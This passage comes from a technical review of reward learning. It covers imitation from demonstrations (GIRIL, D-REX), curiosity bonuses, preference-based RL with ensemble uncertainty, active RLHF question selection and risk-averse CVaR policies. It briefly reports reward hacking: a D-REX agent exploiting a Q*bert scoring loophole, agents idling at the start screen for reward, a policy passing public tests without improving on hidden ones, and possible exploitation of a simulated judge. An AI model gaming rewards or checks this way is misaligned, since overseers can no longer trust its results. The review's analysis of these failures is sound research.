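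In practice, the network predicts some new situations well and makes errors even on the demonstration. Those errors arise partly because the decoder receives z during training but a blended action when GIRIL computes rewards. Still, this reward tends to be low for the demonstrator's behaviour, which is the opposite of what IRL is meant to produce.

### Scores on six Atari games

The demonstrator was a program that Yu and colleagues trained on the true game score for 10 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They recorded its play until it lost its first life, which took between 562 steps in Seaquest and 1,875 in Beam Rider. They then used PPO to train agents on the learned reward for 50 million steps and averaged the agents' true scores over five random seeds.

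They compared GIRIL with four other methods:

- CDIL, which they built for the comparison, also pays the agent for prediction errors. It predicts a compressed description of the next screen instead of the screen itself, and has no random input.
- GAIL, or generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a discriminator to tell the agent's moves from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for fooling it.
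- VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use.
- Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions.

| Game | Demonstration (one life) | Demonstrator (full game) | GIRIL | CDIL | VAIL | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 993 | 669 | 549 | 228 | 186 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 3,202 | 2,557 | 2,864 | 286 | 475 |
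| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 427 | 369 | 36 | 1 | 1 |
| Q*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 42,706 | 30,071 | 10,862 | 8,737 | 298 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 2,022 | 898 | 313 | 0 | 155 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 23,544 | 17,292 | 24,616 | 1,325 | 45 |

On Q*bert, GIRIL scored three times as much as the demonstrator did in full games. It scored more than five times as much as the demonstration it learned from, but that demonstration covers only one of four lives, so the full games are the fairer comparison. On Kung Fu Master, GIRIL beat the demonstrator's full games by 0.2%, and VAIL scored higher than GIRIL.

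The ranking also depends on settings. With the information limit recommended in the original VAIL paper, VAIL scored 54,247 on Q*bert, more than GIRIL. GIRIL's results changed a lot when the researchers divided the rewards by a running estimate of their spread, although rescaling all rewards by a constant doesn't change which policy is best. This step raised the score on Q*bert from 21,080 to 42,706 but cut it on Seaquest from 2,022 to 732. The table shows the rescaled version for every game except Seaquest. GIRIL beats the demonstrator on five games with rescaling throughout, and on four without it.

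### What the random input adds

The scores in the table come from agents trained with w = 1. At that setting, the blended action is simply the agent's real action. The random input drops out, and the family shrinks to a single deterministic reward function. Yu and colleagues also tried four smaller values of w, which do let z affect the reward:

| Game | w = 1 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
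| Space Invaders | 993 | 1,111 | 997 | 1,032 | 1,043 |
| Beam Rider | 3,202 | 3,351 | 3,277 | 3,403 | 3,145 |
| Breakout | 427 | 398 | 419 | 416 | 362 |
| Q*bert | 42,706 | 25,105 | 29,619 | 23,532 | 38,296 |
| Seaquest | 2,022 | 526 | 443 | 433 | 356 |
| Kung Fu Master | 23,544 | 16,521 | 23,848 | 20,389 | 19,969 |

The best of the four settings improved on w = 1 by 12% on Space Invaders, 6% on Beam Rider and 1% on Kung Fu Master. On the other three games, all four settings did worse than w = 1. If z made no difference and scores varied only by chance, the best of the four would still beat w = 1 in four games out of five on average. So the three small gains are not evidence that sampling helps.

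The losses aren't good evidence that sampling hurts, either. With w = 0.999, sampling can't change any number in the blended action by more than 0.001, yet the score on Q*bert fell by 41%. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation than z. The drop on Seaquest may have another cause, because the w = 1 score comes from rewards without rescaling. If the other four columns used rescaled rewards, their Seaquest scores should be compared with 732.

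There is also a reason to expect little from z in principle. GIRIL draws a new z at every step, so the agent can only act on the average reward over z:

E‖ŝ′ − s′‖² = ‖E[ŝ′] − s′‖² + Var(ŝ′)

This is again a single reward function, with a bonus where the prediction varies with z. If a pixel's true value is 0.5 and the decoder predicts 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, the average prediction is correct, but the agent still receives a reward of 0.01. This bonus could change what the agent does, but a fixed reward could include it without any sampling.

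Drawing z once per episode wouldn't make z a hypothesis about the goal either, because training makes it encode the action that leads from one screen to the next. Its spread therefore reflects uncertainty about which button the player pressed, whereas a reward posterior would reflect uncertainty about what the player was trying to achieve.

### How much comes from the demonstration

If z doesn't explain GIRIL's scores, the demonstration might. But GIRIL didn't consistently score higher with longer demonstrations. When Yu and colleagues gave it one, five and ten full games, it scored 414, 384 and 415 on Breakout, and 1,074, 978 and 910 on Space Invaders. They believe that even the short demonstration can reveal the player's intentions, but if so, more play should reveal them better and raise the scores.

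GIRIL's reward encourages an agent to stay alive, even without a demonstration. The reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so every extra step in the game can only add to the return. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of such a bonus in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. They used GAIL with the common reward −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move is the expert's, but fixed D at 0.5 so that the agent received 0.69 for every step regardless of what it did. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to move forwards without falling, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations and did better than behavioural cloning.

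The same bonus is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. With 600 human demonstrations of a robot arm reaching for or pushing a block, the always-positive reward failed completely. Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by also learning a reward for the time after the episode ends. A better discriminator would not have been enough. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. On the nine-cell grid, the agent would then get a return of 1.9R for walking to C1, but about 5.3R for stepping back and forth between A1 and B1 forever.

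Many Atari games reward survival. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained agents whose only reward was +1 for every step. The agents scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, well above GIRIL's 3,202, and 17,074 on Q*bert, above the full-game score of GIRIL's demonstrator. These are the best of three runs with a different implementation, so the comparison is rough. Survival also can't explain everything, since the same agents scored 69 on Breakout and 1 on Seaquest, where a player can keep the game going by doing nothing.

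Curiosity, a reward for outcomes the agent fails to predict, also needs no demonstration. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They hid the ends of episodes to rule out a survival bonus, so dying only returned the agent to the start. With one way of describing the screen, the curious agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys earns points and makes the pattern less familiar. Losing the last life restores a wall of bricks that the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent avoids losing that life. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents may score well because game designers make new sights and points come together. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play.

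Unlike this kind of curiosity, GIRIL predicts raw pixels, which did badly in all the environments where Burda and colleagues compared the options. It also freezes its model, whereas an ordinary curious agent keeps training its model on new observations, so new places become familiar and stop giving reward. GIRIL's reward for a place that looks unlike the demonstration is the same on the thousandth visit as on the first. The demonstration may therefore keep steering the agent away from the situations it covers, which often means forwards in a game that gets harder as it goes on. Training the same model on random play would show whether the demonstrator's skill matters, but Yu and colleagues didn't report such a test.

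The closest thing to one comes from later work by two of GIRIL's three authors. Zhao and colleagues reran GIRIL on six games, with ten seeds and only a tenth of a one-life demonstration. It beat the demonstrator on every game except StarGunner, where it scored 542 against the demonstrator's 22,495. It scored 8,524 on Beam Rider and 76,491 on Q*bert, both far more than in the original tests with longer recordings. The standard deviation on Q*bert was 81,265, larger than the mean. If the original runs varied as much relative to their mean, an average of five runs would have a standard error of nearly half its value, enough to explain the differences between the values of w.

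Their own method, ILDE, adds up three rewards. One is VAIL's reward for imitating the demonstrator, one is GIRIL's prediction error, and the third is a bonus for visiting states unlike the agent's other recent ones. They tested most of the combinations:

| Rewards used | Average score relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 |
| Imitation and bonus | 0.64 |
| Imitation and prediction error | 3.50 |
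| Prediction error and bonus | 4.71 |
| Prediction error (GIRIL) | 4.87 |
| All three (ILDE) | 5.33 |

Every combination that included the prediction error beat the demonstrator by a wide margin on average, and neither combination without it did. Leaving out the imitation reward, the only part that rewards the agent for resembling the demonstrator, lowered performance only slightly. The runs varied enough that the order of the last four rows could be due to chance.

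Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a task in which seeking novelty helps, and that its success doesn't come only from inferring the demonstrator's intent. In simulated robot tasks, where novelty and reward are less closely linked, ILDE's gain over GIRIL was smaller. In one walking task, GIRIL scored 997 and ILDE 998. They also prove a regret bound for a theoretical version of ILDE, but the bound compares the agent with the policy that best combines imitation and prediction error, so low regret doesn't guarantee a high true score.

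Curiosity is more reliable when the agent also receives the true reward. In a nine-room maze, agents that Burda and colleagues trained only on a reward for reaching the last room never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Chen and Xu (2020), in *Policy Gradient from Demonstration and Curiosity*, combine the true reward and a curiosity reward with an imitation reward from a single demonstration. They report more efficient exploration than with two standard algorithms in three grid worlds where only the goal gave a true reward. Curiosity only has to bring the agent to the goal once, because the reward there can then correct the agent's behavior, a correction that a GIRIL agent never gets.

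### Surprise is not the same as information

The maze also exposed a weakness of curiosity. When Burda and colleagues added a television that showed a random channel at the press of a button, the agents took far longer to learn the way to the goal. They could never learn to predict a random channel, so watching the television kept earning them reward.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that this problem doesn't come from poor training. In its example, a machine's alarm either goes off once, after an unknown delay, or never goes off. When the agent starts the machine, it has to choose permanently between inspection and play. If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever go off, but the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, whose probabilities the agent already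 knows. Inspection is better for learning about the machine, since the agent could generate such random digits itself. If it chooses play, it can't tell during any silence, however long, whether the alarm is still to come.

If the reward is the surprise of each observation, every optimal policy chooses play for any discount factor below 1, because the random digits keep surprising the agent even though its forecasts can't improve. If the reward is instead the information gained about which kind of machine this is, every optimal policy inspects. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain.

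The choice of how to measure a change in belief matters, because a poor measure can give more reward to a policy that learns less. Suppose there are four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One policy learns all four at once, and another learns three of them one at a time and never learns the fourth. If the reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the 16 possibilities, the first policy earns 1.875, and the second earns 1 for each bit, or 3 in all. If the reward is the information gained, the first policy earns 4 bits and the second earns 3.

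GIRIL's reward measures surprise rather than information gain, and its frozen model never learns from what the agent sees. An agent that maximised information gain would learn how the game works, but it would learn what the demonstrator wanted only if it also used that knowledge to reinterpret the demonstration, as in the example of the carrot and the treasure.

### Ranking noisy copies of the demonstrator

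A method called D-REX beats demonstrators with a reward that does depend on how they behaved. Brown and colleagues start from the assumption that a demonstrator, however clumsy, does better than random play:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs by noise, with the least noisy as the best.
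4. Train a reward network to agree with the ranking. For runs i and j with total predicted rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network gives j a probability of exp(Rⱼ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)) of being better, and training raises this probability whenever j had less noise.
5. Train an agent on the learned reward.

Suppose the clone clears 20 bricks in Breakout, a half-random copy clears 10, and a random player clears 2. A reward that grows with the number of bricks cleared fits this ranking. It would also score an agent that clears 60 bricks above all three, so the reward can extrapolate beyond the best behaviour in the data.

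Brown and colleagues chose weak demonstrators, programs that had only partly learned their tasks. They gave D-REX ten demonstrations for each of seven Atari games, and one for each of two simulated robots. Adding noise lowered the clones' scores almost steadily, as the method assumes. The learned rewards also correlated fairly well with true scores in most tasks, even on held-out runs by better players. The best of three D-REX agents beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, for example by 7,220 to 2,216 on Beam Rider and 248 to 134 on the racing game Enduro. D-REX failed on Pong, scoring −9.5 against the demonstration's 14. On every Atari game except Pong, it also outscored the agents that received +1 per step, so it had learned more than how to survive.

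The Q*bert result is the most striking but the least informative. D-REX scored 22,544, against 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. GIRIL's scores on this game are high and extremely variable, which would also fit a loophole that only some runs find, though neither GIRIL paper reports one.

D-REX also needed some outside help. Its agents sometimes sat at the start screen forever, collecting a tiny reward. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

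They also prove a condition under which an agent is certain to outperform its demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than

ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 means that the demonstrator must fall short by more than 2, even if the agent's behaviour is otherwise perfect. Outperforming a nearly optimal demonstrator therefore requires an extremely accurate reward.

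Rankings improve accuracy by ruling out reward functions that a demonstration alone cannot. Under simplifying assumptions, each correct comparison between two random trajectories halves the set of candidate reward functions, so ten comparisons leave about a thousandth of it. However, D-REX does not compare random trajectories, and its comparisons are correct only if adding noise makes the trajectories worse.

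On the nine-cell grid, the demonstration doesn't determine the reward in C3, but D-REX would give it a low one. The clone always walks to C1, so only noisy runs reach C3, and D-REX ranks those runs at the bottom. It would do so even if C3 were really worth 20, which would make them the best runs. D-REX can correct a demonstrator's clumsiness, but it steers the agent away from a goal the demonstrator overlooked.

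## Using reward uncertainty to explore when people compare outcomes

Further computation on the same recording cannot correct the low reward that D-REX gives C3, but a person can correct it by watching one run to C1 and one to C3 and saying which is better. The agent produces these runs itself, so the comparisons can include places the demonstrator never visited.

### From comparisons to rewards

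Most methods that learn from people's comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, which D-REX also uses to learn from its rankings. In this model, the probability that a person prefers one of two runs is proportional to the exponential of that run's total reward. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose again that action A gives 1, while B gives 3 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7. The agent never sees its reward, but it can show a person one run of each action and ask which they prefer. The person prefers B 88% of the time if B is good (gives 3) and 12% of the time if B is bad. A preference for B raises the probability that B is good from 0.3 to 0.76, and a preference for A lowers it to 0.05. Asking once before ten episodes and then following the answer gives an expected total reward of 13.6, compared with 10 for always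 taking A and 16 for an agent that knows whether B is good.

Comparisons of short clips can reveal potential shaping, which demonstrations never do. In the earlier example of shaping, stepping from A1 to B1 gave 4.5 instead of 0. A person judging by the shaped reward would prefer a clip of this step to a clip of the step from A1 to A2 about 99% of the time, while a person judging by the true reward would have no preference. Comparisons can only distinguish the two rewards this way if people judge each clip solely by the reward inside it. Someone who prefers the step to B1 because it leads towards C1 would make the shaped reward look correct.

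Exact posteriors are intractable for large reward networks, so many methods instead train an ensemble of reward models on the comparisons. Some add the disagreement between the models' predictions to the agent's reward, which encourages the agent to explore outcomes whose value is uncertain. Others use the disagreement only to choose which two outcomes a person should compare.

### Rewarding the agent for disagreement

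An early method that pays the agent for disagreement is RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested on simulated robot arms. At training step t, the agent's reward is

mean of the ensemble + b₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ × standard deviation of the ensemble.

The ensemble had three networks with different initial weights, trained on the same comparisons in different random batches. Their outputs lay between −1 and 1 and b₀ was 0.05, so the bonus never exceeded about 0.06 per step. Liang and colleagues tried three values of the decay rate ρ. At 0.0001, the bonus's weight halved about every 7,000 steps.

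Training alternated between letting the agent act and having a teacher compare pairs of 50-step clips from its stored runs. After each round of comparisons, Liang and colleagues retrained the ensemble and recalculated the reward and bonus for every stored step.

RUNE is a form of optimism, but here the agent can learn from the uncertain outcomes it seeks out. The teacher compares clips of them, and the answers reduce the disagreement among the learned reward functions. However, training continued after the teacher had answered the maximum number of questions. Any disagreement left at that point would have stayed, and only the decay of the exploration bonus kept the agent from pursuing it indefinitely.

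The teacher was a program that compared the true rewards of the clips without error. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over five runs, with the smaller of the two budgets that Liang and colleagues tried for each task.

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
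| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Across both budgets, the bonus improved the average in 12 of 14 cases and made no difference in the other two. Most of the individual gains are weak evidence. On Door Close, the success rate without the bonus was 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, which means that four runs succeeded every time and one failed every time, so the whole improvement comes from that one run. Liang and colleagues also tuned the decay rate and reported the best results, an advantage that the agents without a bonus didn't have.

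Both versions used ensemble disagreement to choose questions, so the table isolates the effect of the bonus. It doesn't show that reward uncertainty is the best basis for one. Three novelty bonuses, which ignore the teacher's answers, also sped up learning, but RUNE learned faster than all three on every task where they were compared. On Door Open, the reward learned with RUNE was closer to the true reward than the one learned without a bonus. Using five or seven networks instead of three made little difference.

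### Why the ensemble may need resetting

*Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles et al., 2025) uses a similar bonus to train a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Its method, REC, treats the reward at each step as normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation from an ensemble of five networks. It replaces the Bradley-Terry formula with the probability that a draw from one run's total reward exceeds a draw from the other's. If the means of the totals differ by 1, this probability is 76% when each total has a standard deviation of 1, and almost 100% when each has a standard deviation of 0.2.

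REC calculates the standard deviation of a clip's total reward by assuming that errors at different steps are independent. If the standard deviation is 0.05 per step, this gives 0.35 for a 50-step clip. But each network is a single reward function and may overestimate the reward throughout the clip. If the errors all go in the same direction, the standard deviation of the total is 2.5.

REC also penalises the ensemble when its average standard deviation departs from a target of 0.05, to stop the networks from becoming identical. This pushes the average towards 0.05 however many comparisons the ensemble has been trained on. The disagreement can still show where the ensemble is less certain, but its overall size doesn't measure how much the ensemble has learned.

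The bonus is the absolute value of a random draw with the ensemble's standard deviation. It averages 0.8 times that standard deviation and has no decay schedule, whereas RUNE's bonus starts at 0.05 times. A network with bad predictions can therefore do a lot of damage, because it distorts the average reward and attracts the agent to wherever it disagrees with the other networks. To limit this, Merk and colleagues test every network on the newest comparisons before each retraining and give the worst one new random weights. They expect this to also keep the networks from becoming too similar.

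They added the parts of REC one at a time and compared the best average score during training over three runs. A program answered 1,000 comparisons using a hand-written reward. Besides the drone, they tested a simulated walking robot.

| Version | Walking | Vertical loops |
|---|---|---|
| Training directly on the hand-written reward | 931 | 432 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 719 | 239 |
| With normally distributed rewards | 778 | 281 |
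| With the bonus as well | 829 | 154 |
| With resets as well | 815 | 382 |

Merk and colleagues list the bonus among the changes that helped most on both tasks, but on the drone task the score fell when they added it and rose only after they also added the resets. They didn't test the resets without the bonus, so the resets may account for the entire gain. Chance could also explain much of the pattern, since the standard deviation between runs was 174 with the bonus and 81 after they added the resets.

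The method also worked with a real person, who gave 1,000 usable answers. Training and labelling together took less than five hours. The same person had designed the hand-written reward, yet it agreed with only 61% of their choices, excluding ties. The resulting policy flew loops on a real drone, and the person also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight. But policies trained on the hand-written reward and on plain Bradley-Terry comparisons also flew the loops, so the real flights don't show that the bonus was necessary.

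Networks that train together can quickly stop disagreeing. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, gave a language model five small sets of extra weights and rewarded it for outputs on which these disagreed. In pilot runs, the five sets became nearly identical within two to three rounds of training, and the bonus vanished. A penalty for similarity kept the disagreement at least a thousand times higher. Their rewards came from a program that checked solutions, but the members of a reward ensemble run the same risk when they share data and a training objective.

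### Asking about the pair that divides the ensemble

Human judgements are expensive to collect compared with language model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, therefore treats choosing comparisons as an experimental design problem, where each comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that choosing comparisons based on uncertainty about the reward greatly reduced how many were needed to reach a given performance. They kept the language model fixed and updated only the reward model.

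*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has since combined guided questions with continuous training of the language model, a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated human choices between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

Their reward model is a copy of the language model with several small networks, called heads, on top. One head provides the ordinary reward estimate. Another 100 form an ensemble, each with its own fixed random prior network. All the extra parts add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each batch of 64 prompts, the algorithm works as follows:

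1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. For each pair, all 100 heads predict the probability that the person would choose the first response.
3. The person compares the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance.
4. The answers update the main reward estimate, including the large network beneath it. They then update each of the 100 heads separately, with the large network frozen.
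5. The language model trains on the main reward estimate, and the next batch begins.

Suppose that half the heads predict 0.9 for one pair and the other half predict 0.1, while all heads predict 0.5 for another pair. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, so a single model would give them the same uncertainty. The variance across heads is 0.16 for the first pair and zero for the second. If the heads are right about the second pair, the person is equally likely to choose either outcome, and the choice contains no information about the reward. The algorithm therefore selects the first pair for the person to compare.

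In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the lowest was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a preference could only be about wording.

The new algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training with 200,000. Offline training collects all its comparisons on responses from the original language model, then fits a reward model, and only then improves the language model. The tenfold reduction therefore comes from both updating the two models after every batch and choosing more informative comparisons.

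Asghari and colleagues tested the changes separately. One of their algorithms also updates both models after every batch but picks two of the 16 responses at random to compare. It clearly beat offline training, and guided questions improved on it further. They plot the gap between random and guided questions but don't report how many comparisons the guided questions save, so the tenfold figure can't be credited to exploration alone. Online updating also needed a small positive constant added to each response's training signal, which is the predicted probability that the response beats another, minus one half. Without the constant, performance collapsed after a number of batches.

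They also project a 1,000-fold saving, with one million choices doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. They had only 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection extends the new algorithm's curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. For each method, they fitted the share of responses preferred to the original model's after n choices with the formula

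w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants. Under this formula, every method eventually approaches a perfect score, and the saving from a method with a larger b grows without limit. If either method levelled off beyond the data, the formula would miss it.

The simulated person also judged the final results, so a language model that learned to exploit this judge's errors would have scored well. The test can't detect this form of overoptimisation. Real people may also be less consistent than one fixed reward model.

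### When random questions do just as well

Four years earlier, Gleave and Irving (2022) had tested the same rule, choosing the comparison with the highest variance in predicted choices, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Neither this rule nor a form of Thompson sampling did significantly better than choosing at random. They trained reward models on people's comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 existing comparisons at random and revealed the human answer to the most promising one, until it had 4,096 answers. Gleave and Irving note that a similar rule had helped in about three quarters of the robot tasks and Atari games in a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues.

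To find out why, they replaced the people with a model trained on all the human answers, so that they knew the correct probability of every choice. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed more where its predictions were worse. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, at which point disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar, because each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer.

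This can't be the full explanation, because the heads that Asghari and colleagues used share even more, since they all sit on the same large network. The fixed random priors may have kept these heads' predictions different, and there were more heads. Gleave and Irving also chose among comparisons that already existed, and they warn that this may understate the value of choosing which comparisons to use. Asghari and colleagues compared newly generated responses, so as the language model improved, the comparisons included the kinds of response it had started to give.

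There was also little room for improvement in the summarisation task. A reward model of the same size trained on all 92,858 comparisons predicted people's choices correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so even an ideal choice of 4,096 questions could hardly have gained much. Asghari and colleagues' simulated person, by contrast, followed the choice model that their reward model assumed. They also measured how good the language model became, and a better question can improve both the reward model and then the responses for later questions. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

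*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) later showed that even a good ensemble can produce poor training data if the rule for choosing pairs is wrong. It also used an ensemble of small heads on a frozen network. It chose pairs from the answers of 30 language models, and another language model judged them. One of the rules it tested was double Thompson sampling, which draws two reward functions and compares the best response under each. Models trained on the resulting data did worse than models trained on random pairs. Pairing the best response under one draw with the worst under the other instead produced data that matched or outperformed earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the annotations.

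Double Thompson sampling makes sense if the user has to use the answers, because both are probably good. For training, a clear contrast between a good and a bad answer can be more useful, but asking a person to compare them may reveal almost nothing about the reward. If every head of the reward model predicts a 0.99 probability that the same answer is preferred, the variance is zero, and Asghari and colleagues' rule would not ask for a comparison. To get clear contrasts without asking, their algorithm also trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, using the reward model's scores instead of a person's judgment.

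In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for guided questions over random ones in language models with up to seven billion parameters, even with freshly generated responses. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their rule chose prompts with unpredictable responses, then pairs with a large difference in implied reward. Each round of choosing and updating took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The rule did help with the fragile Gemma-2B model. When this model was trained to be harmless on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and with two of the judges it lost 10 to 12 percentage points on general benchmarks as a result. The guided version lost almost nothing. But the rule used a single model's uncertainty, so these results don't show what ensemble disagreement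 would have achieved.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, estimate the uncertainty without an ensemble by updating a distribution over a reward network's parameters after each comparison. On simulated control tasks, their method needed fewer comparisons and was better calibrated than other Bayesian methods for neural networks.

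### Acting on one sampled hypothesis

Posterior sampling doesn't need a bonus or a separate rule for choosing questions. Feng and Fu (2025) analyse a version that learns from comparisons in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*. In each round, the agent draws a Q-function from the posterior and follows the policy that is optimal for it. A person then compares the resulting run with one from the previous round's policy. Dueling Posterior Sampling instead draws two new hypotheses in every round.

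Feng and Fu prove that the regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their result requires that the set of candidate Q-functions contains the true one and is not too complex, and that draws from the posterior are exact. They identify exact sampling as the computational bottleneck. Approximate draws may work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The bound also contains a factor equal to the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. Feng and Fu give this factor as 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, but the slope of that curve is never above 1/4, so the factor is at least 4. If the total rewards of two runs can differ by 10, the factor is about 22,000. At a difference of 10, a person would prefer the worse run only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so their answers would hardly show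 whether the better run leads by 10 or by 12. According to *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration*, all earlier algorithms for online RLHF need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The paper's algorithm, SE-POPO, needs a number that grows only polynomially.

Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, avoid the separate reward model by sampling from an ensemble of policies. This works because a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight β implies a reward for each response y:

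r(y) = β log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + constant,

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. If β is 1, and a policy gives one response twice the reference probability and another half of it, the implied rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.4. An ensemble of policies is therefore also an ensemble of reward functions.

POETS trains 16 policies that share almost all their weights and differ only in a small addition to the last layer. Each policy gives every observed response its own random weight, which is zero 37% of the time, so the policies learn from different data. To produce a response, POETS picks one policy at random and uses it from beginning to end, as posterior sampling requires. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the ensemble increased training time by 7.7% and peak memory by 16.8% compared with a single policy.

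Menet and colleagues report that POETS needed fewer trials than other methods to find good proteins, molecules and quantum circuits. They also trained a model on 175 programming problems, with rewards based on a few public tests per problem. The gains from POETS on the public tests carried over to the hidden tests, while a single policy with the same kind of extra layer learned to pass the public tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones.

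These experiments rewarded each response with a numerical score, so they don't show how well POETS would explore with people's comparisons. POETS also only roughly approximates the posterior. Menet and colleagues prove a regret bound for exact sampling with a KL penalty, but state that it doesn't formally apply to POETS. The 16 policies start out identical and diverge as they train on differently weighted data, so like other bootstrap ensembles they may agree too much about untried responses. Asghari and colleagues guard against this by including fixed random priors in their model's heads.

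## Cautious policies from few demonstrations

An agent that can get feedback on the reward has reason to explore situations where its candidate reward functions disagree, but one with only a few demonstrations and nobody to correct it may have reason to avoid them. A cautious agent looks for a robust policy, which does acceptably under every reward function that the demonstrations leave plausible.

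### Scoring three routes under five rewards

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal worth 10, and a patch of floor that no demonstration covered lies in the way. The straight route crosses three unfamiliar tiles and has a time penalty of 2. Cutting the corner crosses one unfamiliar tile, with a penalty of 4, and going around crosses none, with a penalty of 7. Five equally probable draws from the posterior give each unfamiliar tile a reward of −5, 0, 1, 2 and 2, respectively.

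| Route | −5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Average | Worst case | Worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −7 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 8 | −7 | 0.5 |
| Corner | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Around | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Going across has the highest average return, going around has the highest worst-case return, and the corner has the highest conditional value at risk (CVaR), shown in the last column. CVaR is the average return over the worst cases, here the worst two of five. Value at risk, which ActiveVaR uses to choose its questions, is only the return at the boundary of the worst cases. It would stay the same if the −5 were −500, whereas CVaR would fall sharply.

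For a return X and a tail containing a fraction q of the cases, CVaR is

CVaR(X) = max over σ of ( σ − E[ max(0, σ − X) ] / q ).

For the corner, σ = 6 gives 6 − (0.2 × 5)/0.4 = 3.5. The formula also works when the tail contains only part of a sample. With five samples, the worst 10% is half of the worst sample, so CVaR equals the worst case. Distinguishing CVaR from the worst case takes many more samples. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some definitions average the highest values instead of the lowest, because the values are costs.

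Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that attending only to the bad cases leads to absurd caution, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises a mixture:

λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 the agent plans with the mean reward, and with λ = 0 it considers only the tail.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

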